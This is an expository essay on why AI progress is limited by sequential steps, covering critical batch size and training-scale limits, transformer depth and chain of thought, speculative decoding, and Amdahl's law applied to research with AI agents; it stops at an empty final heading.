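Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, because averaging the gradient over more examples makes it less noisy, and each step can then safely change the weights more. Once the gradient is nearly exact, adding more examples hardly helps.

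McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off for training a model to a given level of quality with batches of size B:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples. B_crit, the critical batch size, is E_min/S_min.

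| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ of B_crit | 5 | 1.25 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 × B_crit | 1.06 | 17 |

At four times the critical batch size, the program needs 25 percent more steps than the minimum but five times the minimum amount of data. Increasing the batch to 16 times the critical size saves few further steps and more than triples the data needed.

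The number of steps follows the same curve as Amdahl's law. Suppose a developer enlarges the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs, and each step takes as long as before. If the original batch size is B₀, using n times as many GPUs gives a speedup of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n), where s = B₀/(B₀ + B_crit)

If the batch starts at one-nineteenth of the critical size, s is 5 percent and training can become at most 20 times as fast. With 76 times as many GPUs, the batch is four times the critical size and training is 16 times as fast.

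The waste is harder to see than in an ordinary program, where the surplus cores sit idle under Amdahl's law. Here all the GPUs are busy, but much of their work adds little. The run in the example uses 4.75 times as much computing as before to reach the same quality.

McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on tasks that included image recognition and video games. It predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for one image collection to millions for Dota 2.

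### Newer measurements of the critical batch size

The 2018 method estimates the critical size from the noise in the gradients. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly. They took saved copies of two language models from different points in training and continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They looked for the largest batch that did not make the results noticeably worse.

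The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. It followed similar curves in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The older estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch that grew during the run. The model reached a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps. If each step took the same time, training would be about 1.75 times as fast.

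The critical size also depends on the total amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an earlier finding, from a model with 302 million weights, that it grows as

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. For a trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 10 million, so training takes 100,000 steps. For 100 trillion tokens, the batch is 87 million and the number of steps rises to 1.15 million. Larger batches therefore absorb only part of the growth in data, and the chain still becomes 11 times as long.

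In practice, researchers leave a margin below this limit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes reducing the formula's result by 20 percent. But the formula may not hold for other training methods. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches of 2 million tokens did almost no harm in runs of 10.4 billion tokens, although the formula gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens for that much data.

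*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. The 2018 formulas imply that the optimal batch is a single example, because in them a smaller batch always needs less data. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) notes that this conflicts with experiments that use the standard modern training method. He proposes a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and fits it to 246 measurements from earlier training runs. In the fitted formula, the optimal batch size grows as about D^0.57, where D is the amount of training data, so 100 times as much data needs a batch about 14 times as large and about 7 times as many steps.

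Schaipp's formula still has a sequential limit, because even an infinitely large batch leaves some error that only more steps can reduce.

### How much of the chips' speed training uses

Developers measure how well a training run uses its chips by model FLOPs utilisation, which is the amount of arithmetic the model needs divided by the amount the chips could do in the same time at full speed. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a target above 40 percent and warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

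Many real runs fall well short of this target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the main stage of training on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found an average of about 20 percent over two weeks across a group of the company's large clusters. They consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. Reported figures can also be wrong. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54 percent because the software had overcounted the arithmetic that the model needed, while counters in the chips showed 26 percent.

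Low utilisation doesn't necessarily mean poor scaling, because even a single GPU rarely reaches its full speed. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured scaling directly on up to 2,048 H100s in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024).

In their scaled-size test, each GPU always had two examples to process, so the batch grew with the number of GPUs. Going from 128 GPUs to 2,048 reduced the throughput of each GPU by 37 percent, but the power each one drew fell by only 6 percent. Sixteen times as many GPUs processed only about ten times as much text per second. With 2,048 GPUs, the batch contained 4,096 examples of 4,096 tokens each. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size levelled off at this value for a model of the same size. Adding more GPUs in the same way would probably have brought smaller gains in learning as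 well as in throughput.

Scaling was worse in the fixed-size test. With a batch of 32 examples, utilisation fell from 40 percent on 16 GPUs to less than 15 percent on 256, so 16 times as many GPUs made training less than 6 times as fast. Each GPU had too little arithmetic to do between exchanges of data.

Even on small machines, the speedup falls short of the number of chips. *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems* (2026) reports a speedup of 5.99 on 8 GPUs for an unusual type of neural network, which corresponds to a sequential fraction of about 5 percent in Amdahl's formula. The paper attributes the shortfall to communication, so better links between the GPUs might reduce it.

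### How large a training run can become

AI companies have so far responded mainly by building larger machines. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022 and that the leading models of 2024 used about 100,000. It forecasts that one site would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in 2026, with about 160 times the total speed of the GPT-4 machine. By these figures, the number of chips would rise about 19-fold from 2022 to 2026, and the speed of each about 8-fold.

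Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far this growth could go if a training run is limited to three months. They found that, with H100 chips, utilisation would begin to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, extra GPUs still help, but less. When utilisation is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of GPUs, eight times as many GPUs give four times the throughput.

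The model also has an absolute limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. It follows from a short calculation:

- A model with 120 layers needs two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or 480 in a row. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, a training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
- Three months are long enough for about 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
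- A common rule calls for 20 tokens per weight, which allows a model with roughly 400 trillion weights. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of GPUs can get past this limit while the assumptions hold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and says the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. Growing at that rate from Grok 4's size, they would reach the first limit in a little over two years and the latency wall in six to seven years.

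Both limits depend heavily on the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows only as the sixth root of the computing used. Epoch AI estimates that under the D^0.47 formula, utilisation would stay high until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 100 times further. If the batch stopped growing at 16.8 million tokens, the number of steps would rise in direct proportion to the data. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether their measurements agreed with the formula, so how fast the batch can grow remains one of the largest uncertainties about how far training can scale.

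Models with fewer, wider layers would help too, because they have a shorter chain of sequential steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. By the paper's formula relating error to computing, closing a 3 percent gap takes about 1.8 times as much computing. That could be worthwhile for a chain one-eighth as long, but the models tested were much smaller than today's.

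Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect faster hardware to raise the limits less, with better links between chips allowing training runs at most 100 times as large. Money, electricity or data may run out first. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considers power, chip production, data and latency together, and concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030.

### What more computing buys

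Extra chips lead to a more capable model only if developers use them to train a larger model or to train on more data. Scaling laws describe how much the model then improves, usually in terms of its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that, with the best division of computing between model size and data, loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing.

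"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that the number of training steps, which must run one after another, would hardly grow as computing increased. In its formula, the number of steps rises as computing to the power 0.03, so a billion times as much computing needs less than twice as many steps. Later research led to the rule of 20 training tokens per weight, which requires much more data for large models. If batch size also rises as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, that rule gives about 240 times as many steps for the same increase in computing.

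The loss cannot keep falling forever, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a minimum loss to the formula, and treats scaling laws as descriptions of the range that researchers have tested rather than as universal rules. Schaipp quotes a law of this kind, fitted to a later set of experiments:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

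Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.96. Making both ten times as large takes 100 times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.88. The improvement looks small as a 4 percent fall in the total loss, but large as a 56 percent fall in the part of the loss above the minimum.

### From lower loss to useful skills

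A small change in loss can greatly change the probability a model gives to a long text, because loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens. A fall from 1.96 to 1.88 raises the typical probability of an actual 100-token passage by a factor of about 2,000. This measures prediction and doesn't show whether the model can now write a correct program or prove a theorem.

Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model's loss fell on the type of text it had trained on, its loss also fell by a similar amount on other types, such as books and Wikipedia. This is evidence of general learning, but only about text.

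Skills also depend on a model's design and training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that scaling laws usually hold these constant, and examines how they affect what models can do. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports the finding stated in its title. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can therefore differ in useful skills.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4's developers used more pretraining data than anyone before them, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked other companies' improvements in method. The comparison suggests that the largest training run doesn't guarantee the best model. It can't show how much computing contributed, because the companies differed in much more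 than the size of their runs.

Finding good training methods also takes computing. Transformer reports that AI companies use a lot of it on experiments before they commit to a long training run. These experiments can run at the same time, so extra chips may improve a model even when they cannot make its final training run faster. People or AI systems still have to think of the experiments and interpret the results.

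AI has continued to progress quickly, although some forecasters expected the gains from parallel hardware to run out soon. In a forum post written after the release of GPT-4, Brian argued that developers had already made the easy improvements and that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. Developers have since changed their methods while adding chips, so his mistaken forecast doesn't show that hardware alone was responsible for the progress.

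To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, researchers could take one complete training method from 2024 and another from 2026, and use each to train models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing. They could then count how many tasks each of the six models solved, using tasks that were not in any training data. If the old method needed 100 units to match the new one's result with a single unit, two years of better methods would have had the same effect as a hundredfold increase in computing. If the old method's results stopped improving between 10 and 100 units, more chips alone would not be enough to raise ability in that range. The experiment would be affordable only for fairly small models, so it could miss skills that appear only in the largest ones.

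## Does reasoning need steps taken in order?

A trained transformer generates its answers one token at a time. If reasoning steps must be taken in order, extra chips will do little to shorten the wait for an answer to a hard question. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and hardware problems require, explains part of this.

### Problems that seem to resist parallel computing

A problem belongs to the class NC if a parallel machine can solve it very quickly with a feasible number of processors. For an input of size n, the time may grow no faster than a fixed power of log n, and the number of processors no faster than a fixed power of n. A time of log² n, for example, is about 400 steps for a million items. Sorting and matrix multiplication are both in NC. Some problems looked sequential until someone found a new method. Gaussian elimination solves linear equations through a long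 chain of steps, but other methods solve them fast enough for NC.

The larger class P contains every problem that one processor can solve in time that grows as a power of n. A problem in P is P-complete if fast parallel methods can translate every other problem in P into it. An NC method for any P-complete problem would therefore put all of P in NC. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

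The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for given inputs. For example, the inputs might be A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

| Gate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A AND B | 0 |
| 2 | NOT gate 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 2 AND C | 1 |
| 4 | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 |

Each gate here needs the previous gate's result, so the work and the span are both 4. One core can evaluate a million gates in a million steps, but nobody knows a way to evaluate every circuit of that size in a few hundred parallel rounds.

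Many circuits are easier to evaluate in parallel. If a million gates form 1,000 levels, enough cores can evaluate a whole level at once and finish in 1,000 rounds. If each gate's result goes to only one later gate, the problem is in NC even when the chain of gates is long, because a program can combine stretches of the chain before it knows their inputs, much as it does with running totals. P-completeness is therefore evidence that no method is very fast on every circuit, but large speedups on particular circuits remain possible.

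### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares the layers to stages of a parallel circuit. This similarity is why researchers use circuits to study what transformers can compute.

The main result comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which proves that a circuit with a fixed number of levels can reproduce a single pass of a transformer whose numbers have limited precision. The circuit may use threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1, and its size grows only as a power of the input length. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, a small part of NC. If the usual beliefs about these classes are right, no such transformer can solve the circuit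 value problem in one pass for inputs of every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that lets developers train transformers on thousands of chips would also limit how many sequential steps each pass can perform. They add that the limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large model may still solve short cases of a hard problem in one pass.

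Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, adds depth. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from that result at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates if it writes about T steps. For the circuit above, it would write 0, 1, 1, 1. At each step it looks up the next gate's inputs, calculates the output and writes it down.

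They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to do in parallel. The others were combining rearrangements of five items, squaring a number repeatedly, and the circuit value problem. Without written steps, accuracy on the rearrangements was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing one of five answers. With written steps, even a one-layer model could do the repeated squaring.

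To test whether written steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back as input. On the three sequential tasks, these models did worse than those that wrote their steps, especially when they had few layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, but much more if it grows in proportion to the length. According to the paper, training may still not teach a transformer a method that it could carry out in principle.

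A model can add depth without writing text by passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, though these passes still have to run in order. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such models, called looped transformers, can do at least as much with a given number of passes as a model that writes out the same number of steps.

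### Writing one token at a time

*Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that a language model can read all the tokens of a question in parallel, because they are known in advance, but has to write the answer one token at a time. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast the model writes, because the chip must read the model's weights again for each token.

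Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and a chip can read 7 terabytes a second. Reading all the weights for each token takes at least 10 milliseconds, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, produced one at a time, takes at least 100 seconds. Each time the chip reads the weights, it can also use them to calculate the next token for many other users. Ten such chips, each with a copy of the model, can serve ten times as many people, but each person still waits at least 100 seconds.

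Splitting the weights among several chips produces a single answer faster, since each chip reads only its share. But the chips must exchange results within every layer, and the time this takes sets a minimum time per token. Past that point, adding chips increases throughput but doesn't reduce latency.

### Speculative decoding

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) describes a way to produce several tokens per pass of a large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would read a question. The large model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

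Let α be the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token, given that it accepted those before, and let γ be the number of drafted tokens. If α is the same for every token, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With 80 percent acceptance and four drafted tokens, that is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41, or about 3.4.

| Acceptance | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | Unlimited |
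|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |

The limit is 1/(1 − α), which has the same form as Amdahl's limit, with the chance of rejection, 1 − α, in place of the sequential fraction. Longer drafts soon stop helping because rejecting one token discards every token after it. This holds even when a model drafts all the tokens at once, as in *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026).

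*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) stresses that the method speeds up generation only if the accepted tokens save more time than drafting takes. If each drafted token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the large model, four of them add 20 percent, and the speedup falls from 3.4 to 2.8. Acceptance can also be well below 80 percent. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average of 54 percent when a model with 1 billion weights drafted for one with 7 billion. By the formula, four drafted tokens then give about 2.1 tokens per pass. Acceptance was highest for chat and lowest for mathematics, so the method may help least on the problems for which people most want long reasoning.

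### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, more parallel computing is not enough. Progress on them also requires longer chains of computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and give four examples:

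- **Cellular automata.** In Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. This simple rule can carry out any computation, so predicting a distant row is P-complete.
- **Colliding objects.** A formula can give the position of one ball bouncing in a box at any later time. With five balls, each collision depends on the ones before it.
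- **Decisions in sequence.** They construct tasks in which even a nearly optimal choice requires a long calculation.
- **Mathematical questions.** A solution calculates some quantities from others, much like the gates of a circuit.

Some of the evidence comes from training a simulated humanoid to move. A network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. The deeper network had only about a hundredth as many weights, so its advantage did not come from more computing. The board game Hex provides weaker evidence. Programs played better when they examined more positions, but this increased the total amount of computing as well as the length of the chain of steps.

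Running many steps in order does not always add depth. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and refine it over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, if a single pass of such a model's network can solve only TC⁰ problems, the model can solve only TC⁰ problems no matter how many passes it makes.

The hypothesis has several weak points, some of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory covers the hardest cases of a problem, but a parallel method might handle most cases that arise in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. Liu and colleagues note in an online companion to the paper that nobody needs to follow every particle in a room to predict its temperature. For problems outside P, the total amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in order.

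The argument about mathematics is especially questionable. Evaluating general arithmetic circuits is P-complete, but a typical school problem involves only a few calculations, which a model with enough layers could do in one pass. Research mathematics may need much longer chains, but the theory doesn't show how long.

A long chain of dependent steps can also have a shortcut. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) study systems in which each state depends on the previous one. Their method starts with a guess for every state, measures how far each guess is from what the previous one implies, and corrects them all together. It repeats this until the guesses are consistent with one another.

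Whether this is fast depends on whether small errors shrink or grow. If an error shrinks by 10 percent at each step, almost nothing remains after 100 steps, and a few rounds of correction are enough. If it grows by 10 percent, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and the corrections take too long to be useful. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that computing T steps of a predictable system takes time proportional to at most (log T)². Some recurrent networks therefore allow more parallelism than their chain of updates suggests.

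This method requires states that change smoothly, so it doesn't apply directly to written reasoning, where one wrong word or sign can change everything that follows. But it shows that a problem isn't inherently serial just because its steps depend on one another.

### Many attempts or one long chain

Developers can use extra computing to have a model reason for longer, or to have it make many separate attempts and choose the best or most common answer. Experiments that compare the two methods using the same amount of computing have had conflicting results.

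Liu and colleagues cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems, in which longer chains consistently beat majority voting with the same total number of tokens. They also cite results on PhD-level science questions, where a reasoning model called s1 kept improving as it reasoned for longer, while voting levelled off. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), whenever s1 was about to stop reasoning, the program blocked it and added the word "Wait", up to six times. The voting used up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model from which the researchers had made s1, so the comparison measures the effect of reasoning training as well as order.

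*ParaThinker* (2025), which introduces a system that reasons along several paths at once, reports the opposite result. With the same total number of tokens, majority voting exceeded the accuracy at which a single path stopped improving. With 64 paths of about 32,000 tokens each, it was far more accurate than a single path. If the 64 paths run at the same time, the user waits only about as long as for one.

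Both results can be right if longer reasoning helps up to a point and then stops helping. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), earlier studies found that beyond a certain length, one long chain of reasoning does worse than parallel attempts using the same amount of compute. For AI agents, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and test. The best mix of long chains and parallel attempts probably depends on the task and the model's training.

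In *UniT* (2026), a model that revised its image step by step needed 4 images to match the best of 10 generated independently. Revising used less computing, not counting what was needed to judge the images, but the 10 independent images could all be generated at the same time.

### How far independent attempts can go

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and someone can check the answers, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

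1 − (1 − p)^N

| Success rate of one attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running many attempts in parallel is very effective when the model already succeeds fairly often, but useless when it never succeeds. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once a model has solved the easier problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation, so the gains level off.

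Without a way to check answers, even a success rate of 10 percent may not help. If the model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time, a majority vote will usually choose the wrong one, and more votes make this more likely.

Independent attempts are especially inefficient when a solution has many steps. Suppose it has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about once in 5 billion. If the model can check each step and repeat it when it fails, it needs an average of only 125 single-step attempts. Extra chips could try ten versions of each step at once, so that hardly any step would need repeating, but the model would still have to take the 100 steps in order.

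### What the brain's speed shows

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people carry out complex tasks such as recognising an object in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore has time for only about 100 steps in a row. Since recognition takes far more than 100 operations in total, most of them must happen in parallel.

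This is good evidence that recognition can work through many parallel operations and few sequential steps, like a single pass of a transformer. It supports Sotala's inference from the brain to parallel intelligence for recognition, but not for slow deliberation, since an hour of thought leaves time for hundreds of thousands of steps in a row.

That figure is only an upper limit, because people may do many steps one after another that a different method could do at once. For example, they multiply long numbers on paper digit by digit, although multiplication is in NC. We therefore can't tell from slow human thought how many of a problem's steps must be done in order.

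### Experiments that could settle the question

A fair comparison would give one model a fixed budget of, say, 64,000 tokens per problem and split it into one chain of 64,000 tokens, 8 chains of 8,000 or 64 chains of 1,000. Researchers would train a version of the model for each arrangement, so that no arrangement did better just because the model had practised it more. They would run every test with and without a reliable checker, and record the time taken as well as the accuracy. The problems should include circuits with the same number of gates but different depths, which have a known span, and new mathematics and programming problems whose span is unknown.

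If the 64 short chains did as well as the long one on the real problems but failed on deep circuits, the real problems would need few steps taken in order. If only the long chain solved the real problems, that model would need longer reasoning to solve them, though a better method might still shorten the reasoning.

A second test would replace each token in the written steps with a meaningless one. The model would do about as much computing but could not pass on intermediate results in words. Li and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment of this kind, in which writing dots before the answer worked no better than answering directly. Repeating it with current models would show whether they still depend on what the steps contain.

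Researchers could also estimate the work and span of a piece of reasoning by hiding selected earlier paragraphs from the model and checking whether it still wrote an equally good next one. If a solution had 100 paragraphs, but the longest chain in which each paragraph depended on the one before was only 10, then 90 percent of the waiting would be avoidable. If that chain were 95 paragraphs long, more chips would help little unless someone found a different solution with a shorter span.

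## Do more AI workers speed up research?

A research project is also a series of steps. Someone picks a question, writes code, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI systems can speed up some of these steps much more than others, so Amdahl's law applies to the whole project.

### Amdahl's law for a research project

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 40 of them are spent writing code. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, it takes 2 days. The other 60 days of work don't change, so the project takes 62 days and is only 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. To make the whole project ten times as fast with coding at 2 days, the other work would have to shrink from 60 days to 8.

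A laboratory could still run ten such projects at once and get ten times as many results a year, as Gustafson's reply to Amdahl suggests. That helps less when each project builds on the findings of the one before, because each one still takes 62 days.

AI systems do more than write code. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. To use such a list in Amdahl's formula, someone would also have to record how much time each task takes, and update the record often because each task's share of the time changes as AI speeds up the work. In the example, coding falls from 40 percent of the project's time to 3 percent.

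### Waiting for simulations and experiments

Some research steps take time however quickly the researcher thinks. In an online exchange about chip design, one participant argued that each new generation of chips needs long simulations on the existing generation, and that intelligence cannot replace them. Another calculated that if a year of progress includes one month of simulation, removing every human delay would still leave that month, so progress would be at most 12 times as fast. He called this pretty fast, but not the sudden takeoff that some people expect.

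He also doubted that simulation limited the pace of Moore's law. He reasoned that if simulations had to run in a single thread, chip design should have slowed when clock speeds stopped rising, but it didn't. If they could run on many machines, Intel could have bought more and moved ahead of schedule. The first participant answered that companies buy just enough computing to stay on schedule, because more would cost too much. He added that simulations grow with the chips, since a computer from 1980 would need months or years to simulate a processor from 2012.

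The speedup limit of 12 applies to a faster mind as well as to a larger team. A designer who thinks 100 times as fast finishes 11 months of thinking in about 3 days but still waits a month for the simulation, so the whole project goes about 11 times as fast. The earlier description of a speed explosion leaves out this wait.

More equipment can shorten some of the waiting. Suppose a researcher wants to find the first of 1,024 settings at which a machine fails, and each test takes a day. With one machine, testing the middle of the remaining range each day takes 10 days. With 31 machines, the researcher can divide the range into 32 parts on the first day and divide the part containing the first failure into 32 again on the second. The search then takes 2 days, though it needs up to 62 tests instead of 10. More equipment doesn't shorten a single long experiment, such as a clinical trial that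 follows patients for years.

### Workers who repeat each other's work

Extra researchers also add less when several of them try the same idea. We can represent this simply by assuming that output grows as the square root of the number of workers. A hundred workers then produce 10 times as much as one worker, and 10,000 produce 100 times as much.

The square root is an assumption, and the real loss depends on how workers choose their tasks. If 100 workers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they try about 63 different ideas. With a shared list, they could try all 100. If every worker favours the same idea, they try only one. Copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this, because they have the same knowledge and tendencies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies attributed the limits of adding agents to repeated output,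 too little variety and rising coordination overhead.

### A model built on Amdahl's law

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's argument to people who direct AI agents. The model treats a task as E separate decisions. The agent can guess what its user wants for most of them, but a share ν is novel, and a person has to specify those. The person also divides up the task, checks the output and corrects errors. If each of these takes a fixed amount of time per decision, then

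human effort = (ν + dividing + checking + correcting) × E

Better agents reduce the terms in brackets, but doubling the size of a task still doubles the effort. In one comparison with ν at 30 percent, a more capable agent cuts human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36.

The results come from simulations and calculations, so they only show what follows from five assumptions: decisions are independent, each is either novel or routine, someone must inspect the output, the person knows the goal in advance, and the agent doesn't learn during the task. Effort grows in proportion to the size of the task because each decision takes a fixed amount of effort on average. Liang acknowledges that the simulations don't prove the model. The model is consistent with several studies of real programmers, but most of those studies tested AI tools from 2025 or earlier.

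Liang's model also covers teams. With n people, the work takes time cE/n, where c is the human effort per decision and E is the number of decisions, and coordination adds time in proportion to n. Agents increase the coordination time per person, because each person produces more output that the others must fit with their own. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. The team with agents finishes less than twice as fast, but this result depends on coordination times that Liang chose for illustration and did not measure.

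Liang supposes that 90 percent of research labour is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights, each of which depends on the one before. Unlimited agents could then make research at most ten times as fast, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could shorten the chain of insights, but Liang attributes that gain to faster thinking rather than to more agents.

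Several groups can test rival ideas at once, which shortens the search whenever the first idea would have failed. The claim that extra agents cannot speed up insight at all is therefore the weakest part of this argument. Liang also accepts that an AI able to explore and check its own results could avoid the limit, and finds this plausible in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof.

### Google's test of agent teams

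*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first type of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent gave out the work and checked it. In the third, all the agents discussed the task with one another. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion among the others. Single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and total budget of steps.

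| Task | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes in the average score. In financial analysis, a lead agent could have others search regulatory filings and news at the same time, and the score rose from 35 percent to 63 percent. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft the object. A team still divided these steps among three agents, two of which did nothing useful, and spent much of its budget on messages.

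Teams tended to do worse than one agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues used the features of a task and a team to predict the best arrangement, and were right in 87 percent of the cases they had set aside for testing. But their formula for predicting the actual score explained only about 37 percent of the variation.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of whether teamwork improves results but a poor test of speed, because the agents in a team can work simultaneously. A team that scores 2 percent lower may still be the better choice if it finishes in a third of the time, but the scores don't measure time. The software tests also used only 20 problems per arrangement, so small differences in their scores are weak evidence that one arrangement is better than another.

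### Agents that blocked one another

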